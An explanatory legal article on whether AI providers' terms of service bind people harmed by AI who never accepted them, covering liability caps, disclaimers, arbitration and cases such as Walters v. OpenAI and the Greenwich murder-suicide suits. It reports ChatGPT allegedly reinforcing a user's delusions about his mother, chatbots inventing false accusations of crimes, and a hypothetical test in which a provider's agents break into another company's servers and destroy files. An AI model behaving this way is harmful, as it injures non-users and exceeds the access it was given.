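# Harms to people who never agreed to an AI provider's terms

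## Who is harmed without agreeing to anything, and what do AI providers' terms say?

Terms of service are the standard contracts that companies attach to online products. AI providers, the companies that develop AI models and offer them to others (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), rely on them heavily. Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 generative AI products in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* and found that all of them came with terms. Much of the text in such contracts deals with what happens when something goes wrong. A disclaimer states that the provider does not promise accurate, safe or suitable output. A liability cap limits how much the provider will pay. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with a ban on class actions. An indemnity is one side's promise to cover the other's losses when a third person sues.

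Some of the people AI systems harm are non-users, meaning they never accepted the provider's terms for the use that caused the harm. Most of the court cases about non-users are in the United States, where the law differs on several points from European and British law.

Non-users can be harmed in very different ways. A man uses a chatbot to plan an assault on a neighbour who has never used one, then carries it out. A chatbot falsely tells a stranger that a town councillor was convicted of fraud. An office worker uses an image generator to turn a colleague's photograph into a fake nude and posts it. A landlord turns a family away because of a low score from screening software that another firm built on a provider's model. A delivery robot runs into a pedestrian. During an internal test, a provider's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) get into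 another company's servers and wreck the files there.

The number of people between the provider and the injured person varies considerably across these examples. In the neighbour's and the colleague's cases, a user intended the harm. Nobody need have meant to harm the councillor, since the person who asked the question may have believed the answer. The family had a contract with the landlord, the landlord with the software firm, and the software firm with the provider, but the family never made an agreement with the company that trained the model. No user was involved in the case of the damaged servers.

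*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI providers' contracts, points to the use of xAI's chatbot Grok to make child sexual abuse material. X, the social network on which Grok runs, responded by repeating that only users are responsible for what Grok generates. That may well be an accurate description of X's agreement with its users, but the child in the picture made no agreement with X.

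### Contract, tort and privity

A contract is a set of promises that courts will enforce because the parties agreed to them. Agreeing online takes very little. American courts treat terms of service as contracts although almost nobody reads them. Yannis Bakos and colleagues, whose work Newman and Sawicki cite, found that 0.2 per cent of the internet users in a large sample clicked through to the linked terms. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a person enters a contract by confirming that she accepts it or by otherwise using the service. The councillor in the example did neither, because somebody else typed the question, and so is not a party to the contract.

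Under the doctrine of privity, a contract gives rights and duties only to those who made it. Suppose a shopkeeper and a delivery firm agree that the firm will never owe the shopkeeper more than $100. If one of the firm's vans then knocks down a cyclist, the firm has no obvious way to use that limit against her, because she never agreed to it. But courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract that the parties meant to benefit her (as a third-party beneficiary), and they sometimes hold a person who signed nothing to an arbitration clause. Both exceptions are narrow, so privity remains the starting point.

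The cyclist's claim is in tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue without a contract, and the most common one is negligence. To win, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. The duty is clear in the cyclist's case, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot developer owes one to a stranger whom a user decides to attack. Without a duty, the claim fails however careless the developer was.

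Strict product liability removes one of those hurdles. A person injured by a defective product can recover from the company that made or sold it without proving that anyone was careless, though she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A pedestrian hit by a robot because its sensor was faulty has a fairly ordinary claim of this sort. A claim over words on a screen is harder, because the claimant would first have to persuade a court that the words, or the software behind them, count as a product. The councillor would more naturally sue for defamation, the tort of making a false statement to others that damages someone's reputation.

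A non-user cannot complain that the provider broke a promise, because it promised her nothing. But she has not given up any legal rights either, while users may have given up many of theirs. American courts generally enforce terms that waive a customer's negligence claims, and according to Newman and Sawicki they do so increasingly. Courts used to treat such a waiver as a defence in tort and tested it against public policy, a test fairly friendly to injured people. They now more often treat it as a contract term and ask only whether it is unconscionable, meaning unfairly obtained and unfairly one-sided, which is hard to prove.

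### The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have their own version. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and cover its chatbot Claude. Each is written as an agreement between "you" and the company. Business customers sign different agreements, in which the provider sometimes indemnifies the customer. Anthropic's October 2025 text was still in place in July 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, a tracking page, still showed OpenAI's January text in October 2026. OpenAI revised a supplement, its *Service terms* (2026), on 13 November.

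Both companies offer their services "as is" and disclaim every warranty, or promise about quality, that the law allows them to disclaim. OpenAI's users accept that they use output at their "sole risk" and acknowledge that it may not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts". That acknowledgement describes the councillor's problem quite closely, but it comes from the user asking about her. Anthropic extends its disclaimer to "Actions", its word for things Claude does on a user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data.

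OpenAI excludes indirect, incidental, special, consequential and exemplary damages, and limits its total liability "under these Terms" to $100 or the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic excludes direct damages as well, and sets a cap of $100 or six months' fees. A user who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, and someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from either. Both companies add that the limits apply only as far as the law permits.

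The two texts differ in ways that may matter in court. Anthropic's cap covers claims in contract, tort "(including negligence)" and anything else. OpenAI's cap has no such list, so a user injured through OpenAI's negligence could at least argue that her claim does not arise "under these Terms". Anthropic's cap limits the company's liability "to you", but the exclusion one paragraph earlier does not contain those words. In that exclusion, Anthropic denies liability for any damages "in any way related to" the services. Read literally, this includes the damages of an assaulted neighbour, though she can answer that she never agreed to the paragraph.

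Both companies give some outsiders rights under these clauses, but neither includes victims. OpenAI names its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors as intended third-party beneficiaries of its limitation of liability, and Anthropic does the same for its licensors, distributors and service providers. These are firms that a victim might sue alongside the provider.

OpenAI's terms make users responsible for "Content", which includes both prompts and output, and for ensuring that it breaks no law. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for everything they submit and for "all Actions". The terms differ more on indemnities. OpenAI requires one only from businesses and organisations, and it covers third-party claims arising from their use of the services. Anthropic requires every user to indemnify it for losses from their use, or "alleged use", of Claude and from any violation of a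 third party's rights. This indemnity includes legal fees, lets Anthropic take over the defence of the case, and has no exception for losses that Anthropic helped to cause. If the neighbour sued Anthropic over an assault planned with Claude and won, the attacker would, on this wording, owe Anthropic the whole sum, though Anthropic could recover only what the attacker was able to pay.

OpenAI used to require ordinary ChatGPT users to indemnify it against any liability that arose from their dealings with the service. It did so when *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the terms of 13 generative AI services between January and March 2023. In its early terms, the image generator Midjourney warned that if a user knowingly infringed somebody's intellectual property and cost the company money, it would "come find you and collect that money from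 you".

The companies handle disputes in opposite ways. OpenAI and its users agree to arbitrate any claim "arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services", including claims that arose before the terms existed. A private organisation, National Arbitration and Mediation, runs the proceedings. Users give up class actions and jury trials, but they can still use small claims courts and can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitrators hear them in batches of up to 50. The phrase "relating to these Terms or our Services" is broad enough to describe the neighbour's lawsuit, but the sentence begins "You and OpenAI agree", which names only the user and OpenAI.

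Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause and no class waiver. Users must bring disputes in the state or federal courts of San Francisco, under California law, and by using the service they also "waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". Courts elsewhere seem unlikely to enforce so broad a waiver as written.

A few of the rules exist largely to protect non-users. OpenAI forbids users to rely on output about a person for decisions that have a legal or material effect on that person, such as credit, employment, housing, insurance and medical decisions. A landlord who pasted a family's application into an ordinary ChatGPT account and acted on the answer would be in breach. OpenAI's service terms also forbid using its image and video tools to reproduce a person's likeness without their express consent. Anthropic forbids using Claude to deceive anyone,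 get into systems without authorisation, or violate rights of privacy and publicity. However, users make these promises to the provider, and the provider decides what to do about a breach. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend an account whose use could harm "anyone else" but don't require it to.

| | OpenAI, consumer terms outside Europe | Anthropic, consumer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "As is", no warranties; users rely on output at their sole risk | "As is" and "as available"; the user bears the risk of output and of actions |
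| Damages excluded | Indirect, incidental, special, consequential, exemplary | All kinds, direct damages included |
| Liability cap | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Indemnity owed to the provider | By businesses and organisations only | By every user |
| Disputes | Arbitration, no class actions, 30 days to opt out | Courts in San Francisco, class actions possible |
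| Whom the wording binds | "You" and OpenAI throughout; for the indemnity, "you" only as a business or organisation | "You" and Anthropic throughout; the cap covers liability "to you", while the exclusion of damages names no particular claimant |

Microsoft's terms for Copilot look more like OpenAI's. In the copy that Newman and Sawicki collected in the first half of 2025, users agree to "binding individual arbitration" of any dispute, and Microsoft defines "dispute" to be "as broad as it can be". The exceptions are intellectual property disputes and cases that either side takes to small claims court. Unlike nearly every other provider in Newman and Sawicki's sample, Microsoft applies the law of the state where the user lives. Google applies the same general terms to its chatbot Gemini as to its other products. In the European version that Pandit and colleagues examined, Google disclaims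 warranties, as the other five companies in the study do, but it is the only one that does not use the phrase "as is".

### How widespread the clauses are

Of the comparative studies, *Terms of (Ab)Use* bears most directly on non-users because it asks who is liable for chatbots' output. It covers six chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek from China and Le Chat from the French company Mistral. It leaves Meta and xAI for later work. The researchers used 59 questions to analyse the 21 documents that formally made up the chatbots' contracts on 6 November 2025. Two annotators read each service's documents separately. In 57 instances only one had recorded a particular point, and in 29 they had recorded different things. They resolved every case by rereading the documents with a colleague experienced in legal terms.

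The annotators recorded whether each service's terms make the user liable for output that breaks the rules, make the provider liable, divide liability between them or don't address it. Pandit and colleagues report that all six services hold the user liable and accept no liability themselves, with particular emphasis on complaints by third parties. They consider this unworkable because output depends on the model, the provider's hidden instructions and the user's prompt, and the user controls only the prompt. They write that a user who gets bad output can only change her input and hope for the best.

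They also found that Mistral's terms forbade customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. People injured in an incident are often not customers, and a regulator may learn of it only through a customer's report.

The study covers only the terms for consumers in the European Union, and the American versions differ in places, such as the arbitration clauses. The annotators recorded what the contracts contain and did not assess whether a judge would enforce them. European consumer law may invalidate some of the clauses they found, and every provider except DeepSeek acknowledged that the consumer's local law applies. Several of the companies changed their documents soon after the study, and in March 2026 Pandit and colleagues were working through the new versions. Their preliminary view was that several of the main problems remained.

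The pattern is older than their study. In early 2023 Edwards and colleagues found that almost every service made users bear the risk that its output infringed copyright, and no provider acknowledged that the way it trained its model might cause infringement. They thought the providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks that pass on what other people write. But a chatbot company's own system composes the text. That difference is the main point in the councillor's case, because no third person wrote the sentence about her conviction.

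The best counts for the American market come from Newman and Sawicki. They combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. After exclusions, they had 86 products, from large chatbots to obscure image tools. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each product's terms by hand, and Newman and Sawicki resolved the differences.

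Of the 86 sets of terms, 84 exclude or limit warranties and 73 contain language meant to defeat negligence claims. Arbitration clauses appear in 47 sets, and 44 have class waivers. By comparison, Andrea Boyack's earlier survey of 100 online firms outside the AI business found arbitration clauses in 66 per cent. Virtually all the terms include indemnities from users. The counts describe the first half of 2025, and 83 of the 86 contracts allow changes without the other side's consent, so individual entries will have gone out of date.

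Some of the negligence language Newman and Sawicki found covers much more than the user's own injuries. Adobe, in the terms for its image generator Firefly, disclaims "all liability for any actions resulting from your use" of its services. If a user makes a fake nude of a colleague and she sues, her lawsuit results from that use in the ordinary sense of the words. Newman and Sawicki think clauses like this one go further than any that earlier studies found, and they call their enforceability against users unclear. To enforce the clause against the colleague, Adobe would also have to explain why it applies to someone who never agreed to it.

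The other surveys also take the customer's point of view. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) covers 20 standard contracts from 13 providers for customers in Britain and Europe, and looks at the provider's duties and its liability for breach of contract. Scholars in this field mostly ask whether the terms treat the customer fairly. People who are neither customers nor users come up mainly as "third parties" whose claims a user must answer for.

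This way of dividing responsibility is somewhat harder to justify for agents. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently leave correctness, safety and legality to the user. He objects that the documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended. That is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggested line before accepting it, but less so when the software plans and makes a long series of changes that nobody looks at until the end.

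OpenAI has since stated the principle in full in the November 2026 version of its service terms. Under those terms, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent. They are responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on their behalf, and they must supervise it in proportion to the risk. So if a user's agent emails a false accusation to somebody's employer, OpenAI can cite a clause that makes the user responsible for the email, at least as between the user and OpenAI. It could cite no such clause if its own agents damaged another company's servers during an internal test, because only OpenAI would have given the agents their access and instructions, and the servers' owner would have accepted no terms.

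## Do liability caps and disclaimers limit what a non-user can recover?

Liability caps and disclaimers generally do not bind non-users as contract terms. OpenAI's $100 cap is part of its agreement with the user, so it does not limit what a neighbour whom the user assaults can recover. American courts settled this principle decades ago in cases about cars. A disclaimer can still be used as evidence against a non-user's claim. Defamation depends on how readers understood a statement, so a warning on the reader's screen can weaken the claim of somebody who never saw it. That happened in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), apparently the first defamation lawsuit over a chatbot's answer.

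### How injured outsiders got past the contract

In the nineteenth century, privity blocked many injury claims as well as contract claims. An English court held in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) that an injured mail-coach driver could not sue the man who had contracted with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair, because the driver was not a party to the contract. American courts mostly followed the same rule, with exceptions for poisons and other things they considered inherently dangerous.

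In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court abandoned the general rule that a manufacturer owes a duty of care only to its direct buyer. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick relied on the rule because he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that if careless manufacture will make a product dangerous, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the first buyer will use it without testing it again, the manufacturer owes those people reasonable care whatever the contracts provide. "We have put its source in the law," he wrote of the duty. A manufacturer therefore seems unable to limit that duty through a contract with someone else.

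Unlike MacPherson's case, *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 1960) involved a signed disclaimer. Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth as a gift for his wife, Helen, and he alone signed the order form. In the 65 lines of small print on the back, Chrysler, the manufacturer, promised to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and excluded every other warranty and liability. Ten days after delivery, when the car had gone 468 miles, Helen was driving at about 20 miles an hour when something cracked under the bonnet. The steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall.

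Chrysler and the dealer relied on the small print and argued that Helen had no contract with them. The court held the disclaimer void as against public policy. It agreed that Helen was not a party to the purchase, but it extended the implied warranty of merchantability (a promise the law reads into a sale that the goods are fit for ordinary use) to the buyer's family and anyone else using the car with his consent.

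The court had to deal with the disclaimer because the claim that went to the jury was for breach of warranty. The warranty arose from her husband's purchase, so Helen was seeking the benefit of a contract she had not signed. An outsider who does that risks taking the contract's limits along with its benefits. Under the official commentary to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that nearly every American state has adopted, a seller may limit the remedies of both its buyer and outsiders who benefit from the buyer's warranty. A non-user injured by a chatbot therefore usually does better to sue in tort than to rely on the provider's promises.

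California moved product claims out of contract law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman's wife had given him a power tool, which threw a piece of wood at his head. The manufacturer argued that he had complained too late under warranty rules. The court held the manufacturer liable in tort even without a warranty, in an opinion reprinted in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*.

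Unlike Helen Henningsen and William Greenman, Anna Waters was not using the product that injured her. In April 1962 she was driving in Los Angeles when Sandra Elmore's nearly new Rambler swerved across the road and hit her car. An engineer thought the Rambler's drive shaft had come loose. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed Waters to sue the manufacturer and the dealer in strict liability, reasoning that this liability is imposed by law, not assumed by agreement. The court had already held in an earlier case that it was "immaterial" that a dealer had restricted its liability by contract. It thought bystanders deserved more protection than buyers, if anything, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable make, while a person in the oncoming lane can't.

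Under the same opinion, the manufacturer and the dealer could "adjust the costs of such protection between them", so a contract might decide which of them finally bore the loss, but Waters could recover from either. Other states followed, including Arizona, where the court in *Caruth v. Mariani* called contract concepts "foreign" to strict liability and applied the doctrine even where a manufacturer had tried to limit it.

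The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law courts often follow, stated the rule in 1998 in section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under that section, disclaimers, limits on remedies, waivers by buyers and similar clauses neither bar nor reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to persons from a new product. The section protects even a buyer who signed such a clause, so in AI cases it would mainly benefit users. A user injured by a chatbot might rely on it to escape the $100 cap if the court accepted the chatbot as a product, which is still in dispute.

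A non-user can also rely on section 18, but she has the older and simpler argument that she never agreed to the provider's terms. That argument applies even to losses the section doesn't cover, such as a ruined reputation or files wiped from a company's servers. Tort law restricts claims for purely financial loss, but it does so independently of the provider's terms.

British law is much the same. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords let a woman sue the maker of a ginger beer that a friend had bought for her and that she said contained a decomposed snail. Since 1999, a statute has allowed people outside a contract in England to enforce terms made for their benefit, but it does not allow two parties to impose burdens on a third.

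### The two estates from Greenwich

Two lawsuits over the same pair of deaths allow a fairly direct comparison between a non-user and a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had been talking with ChatGPT for months before he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself on 3 August 2025, in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The estate alleges that the chatbot intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports that when a blinking printer in Adams's home office disturbed Soelberg, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was a surveillance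 device. He believed that Adams had tried to poison him through his car's vents, and the chatbot allegedly presented this as part of a wider assassination plot. According to the complaint, Adams never used ChatGPT.

Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court the same month. Both estates bring the same claims: strict liability and negligence over the design and the lack of warnings, breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which is a claim the dead person could have brought if they had lived. Soelberg would have used ChatGPT under the December 2024 terms, which have the same main clauses as the January 2026 version.

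| Clause in OpenAI's terms | Against Adams's estate | Against Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| "As is"; output at the user's sole risk | Not binding, but possible evidence of what OpenAI told Soelberg | A possible defence to negligence, weak against strict liability |
| No indirect or exemplary damages | Not binding; the estate is asking for punitive damages | OpenAI could try to exclude punitive damages |
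| Cap of $100 or 12 months' fees | Not binding | At most, a limit on claims "under these Terms" |
| User responsible for content | Not binding, though a jury can blame Soelberg for the killing itself | OpenAI could cite it to put more of the fault on him |
| Indemnity | No effect on what the estate recovers | None owed, because he was a consumer |
| Arbitration | Binding only under an exception for non-signatories | OpenAI could invoke it against the estate |

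The first row matters for Adams's estate because a manufacturer normally warns users, since it can't reach everyone a user might hurt. If OpenAI's warnings to Soelberg were adequate, the claim that it failed to warn would be weaker, even though Adams, his mother, saw none of them. But a general notice that answers may be inaccurate is probably a weak defense against the allegation that the chatbot confirmed Soelberg's delusions for months.

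The cap is the most drastic clause for Soelberg's estate. On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, it would limit the recovery for his death to about the price of a year's subscription. The estate could answer that its claim falls outside "these Terms" and cite section 18. It could also cite *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), in which a skier had signed a rental agreement giving up his claims over the equipment. A California appeal court let the agreement defeat his negligence claim but not his strict liability claim. OpenAI's wording may not bar even a negligence claim, because California judges expect a release to be clear, and the wording concerns the risk of relying on output and does not mention death or injury. Statutes also restrict such clauses in cases of wilful harm.

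A relative of the user can be worse off than a stranger, because some relatives' claims derive from the user's own. The New Jersey court called Claus Henningsen's claim for the loss of his wife's society "a derivative one, stemming from his wife's right". A survival action by the user's estate normally fails if the user validly gave up the claim, because the estate stands in the user's place.

Wrongful death claims are more complicated because they compensate survivors for their own loss, and the survivors accepted no terms. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old had signed a release before the scuba-diving course in which he died. A California appeal court held that he could not sign away his parents' claim, but the parents still lost because he had accepted the risk, so the organisers had broken no duty to him. In *Bowen v. Kil-Kare* (1992), Ohio's Supreme Court held that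 a racing driver's release did not defeat his wife's claim for the loss of his companionship, because she had signed nothing. The terms a user accepts might therefore reduce what non-users in the user's family can recover, depending on the state and the claim. None of this affects Adams's estate, because its claims are based on an injury to her.

No court had ruled on these questions by the spring of 2026, and the early orders were about procedure. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court approved joint handling of twelve lawsuits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), including the one by Adams's estate, which opposed joint handling. He halted all challenges to the pleadings until a coordinating judge took over. The lawyers who asked for coordination had described their cases as involving "consumers injured or killed" through use of ChatGPT,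 which fits Soelberg but not his mother.

OpenAI then asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case of Soelberg's estate because of the parallel state case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports no other ground for the request. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, writing that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law and that there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions that led to Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged those that led to her son's suicide, and that the company may have known about one risk and not the other. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) makes the same distinction. The two estates may therefore get different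 answers on these questions before anyone argues about the terms.

### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the warned reader

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages he pasted in from the complaint. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. Riehl tried again, and it produced a summary of a document it had not read. According to the summary, quoted in Ballard Spahr (2024), the complaint was against Mark Walters, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation.

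Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. He had nothing to do with the case, and no one had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In January 2024 Gwinnett County Superior Court's one-paragraph *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let his suit proceed without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ended the suit by granting OpenAI summary judgment, meaning she found no factual dispute that needed a trial.

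The judge's first reason was that a statement is defamatory only if it conveys something factual about the person, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output that way. OpenAI's terms and a notice in the ChatGPT interface warned that answers could be wrong. ChatGPT had also just told him that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT "repeatedly warned" him. Riehl had the real complaint, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The judge found that his not believing the accusation was enough on its own to defeat the claim.

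The judge also found no fault. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He had no evidence of either. Even under the easier standard of negligence, he had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. The judge declined to treat releasing a model that sometimes invents things as careless in itself. Here too, she considered OpenAI's warnings to users, this time as a sign of care.

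Walters also could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires, and he could not rely on presumed damages without proof of malice.

Wilson Sonsini (2025), OpenAI's law firm, correctly calls these "multiple independent grounds". Walters would have lost even without any disclaimers, because the one reader who saw the statement disbelieved it and did nothing. The decision also came from a Georgia trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. But any provider can use the reasoning about warnings, which does not depend on contract. The notices on Riehl's screen would have had the same effect on what he understood if he had never accepted OpenAI's terms. The objection that Walters was not a party to those terms would defeat a liability cap, but it does not affect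 the reasoning about warnings.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argued against using disclaimers to defeat libel claims in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). A newspaper that prints a false accusation can be liable even if it warns that the accusation may be only a rumour, because readers may still believe it and the accused person's reputation may suffer. Volokh also pointed out that AI companies promote their models as reliable, for example by advertising their exam scores. That seems inconsistent with a defence that no reasonable person would trust the models.

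A warning attached to every answer, true or false, also does not help the reader tell which answers are false. If such a warning always prevented an answer from counting as a statement of fact, no chatbot answer could defame anyone, even though the person an answer is about, who has the most to lose, would have had no chance to read the warning or object to it.

In the ruling's defence, Judge Cason was writing about a reader in Riehl's position, and Riehl was unusually well informed. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case bogus and welcomed the court's refusal to make a company liable for every hallucination, or statement its chatbot invents. He read the opinion as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice, which would give it strong protection against claims by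 public figures. He was less pleased with the references to industry standards, which he expects to lead to expensive arguments about what the standards are.

The narrow reading of the ruling is probably the better one. A message that the program cannot open a document is strong evidence of how a reader should understand the next answer, but a sentence in terms of service that hardly anyone opens is weak evidence. When a chatbot describes the town councillor as a convicted fraudster, the person who asked may have seen a short notice under the answer. If that person sends a screenshot of the accusation to a local newsletter, its editor may have seen no notice, and OpenAI would have a much weaker argument about what the editor understood.

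English law has long allowed disclaimers to affect claims outside contract. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a client. The agency had no contract with the bank, and it lost its case because the reference it received said it was given "without responsibility". A 1977 statute now requires many such disclaimers to be reasonable.

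### Readers who believed the answer

Later plaintiffs have brought facts that Walters lacked. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, a summary shown above Google's search results. The summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices, when he had sued other companies in the industry. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it seeks more than $100 million. If customers did cancel because of the summary, a label about possible mistakes evidently did not stop them from believing it. Wolf River can also argue that it is not a public figure and so need only prove negligence.

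Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over output that falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. In both cases he alleged that the falsehoods continued after he reported them to the company. Such notice would probably help a public figure prove actual malice more than anything Walters had, because a company that has received a specific complaint can't easily claim ignorance, even if it has disclaimers.

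Google responded that Starbuck had not identified anyone who was misled, the argument from *Walters*, and that he had obtained the statements by misusing tools meant for developers. The first argument might carry less weight in some European courts. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok repeating a false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received public money. Under German law a claimant can get such an order without proving fault or loss.

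### A user's misuse and somebody else's claim

OpenAI has also used its terms to characterise a user's conduct as misuse. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued both for themselves and as his successors, according to their *First Amended Complaint*. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. It cited its rules that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also cited the clause that users rely on output at their sole risk, and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

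California allows minors to cancel most contracts, so OpenAI might have trouble enforcing these rules against Adam as promises. But it can argue misuse without enforcing them, because misuse in product liability is a defence about causation, and a company can point to its rules as evidence of the use it intended. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. A company that forbids a use in writing has plainly thought of it, so the ban on self-harm may help the Raines on foreseeability, while also helping OpenAI show that it took some care. Even if misuse is not a complete defence, a jury may still reduce what the parents recover by Adam's share of the fault, because both their own claim and his depend on what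 happened to him.

If OpenAI made the same argument against Adams's estate, it would be relying on Soelberg's breach of a rule against using ChatGPT to harm others, not on any breach by Adams. She had no control over his account, and no doctrine makes a victim responsible for her killer's broken promises. OpenAI would have to argue that his conduct was so unforeseeable that it relieved the company of its own responsibility, and the rule would again be evidence that OpenAI had foreseen such conduct.

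A user's wrongdoing can still reduce what a non-user collects. In California each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain or the loss of a parent's company, but remains liable for all the economic loss. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), an assailant attacked a customer in a bar's car park. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the assailant, 20 per cent on the bar for poor security, and 5 per cent on the victim, and the appeal court limited the bar's liability for non-economic damages to 20 per cent. If a jury awarded a victim's family $6 million in non-economic damages and put 20 per cent of the fault on a chatbot company, the company would owe $1.2 million, and the family would have to seek most of the rest from the attacker. California law may not govern a killing in Connecticut. Where such a rule does apply, the reduction results from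 the attacker's share of the fault, so it would be the same if the provider had no terms of service.

In a lawsuit brought by a victim who was a stranger to the ChatGPT user, OpenAI's reported defence relies on tort law. The woman sued in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

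## Can a non-user be forced into arbitration?

A non-user usually can't be forced into arbitration, because a court normally sends a dispute to an arbitrator only if both sides agreed to that. American courts recognise about half a dozen exceptions, and companies have invoked them against children, spouses, bereaved parents and victims of theft. The risk is greatest for people close to a user and very small for a complete stranger, such as the assaulted neighbour.

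An arbitration clause changes who decides a claimant's case and what she can find out, though it does not limit the sum she can recover. According to *Arbitration Agreement Enforceability*, a note for companies by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, arbitration is confidential, gives each side less access to the other's documents and leaves few grounds for appeal, and arbitrators are less likely than juries to award enormous sums. The reduced access to documents may matter most in a claim against an AI company, because most of the evidence of what it knew about a risk is in its own files.

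### State law decides whom a clause binds

The Federal Arbitration Act makes courts enforce written arbitration agreements as they enforce other contracts. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. Carlisle* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court established that state law determines whom an agreement binds. Three men had invested in a tax shelter that the tax authorities later found illegal. Their companies had signed contracts containing an arbitration clause with an investment manager, Bricolage. When the men sued their accounting firm Arthur Andersen and several other advisers, the defendants tried to enforce the clause although they had not signed the contracts.

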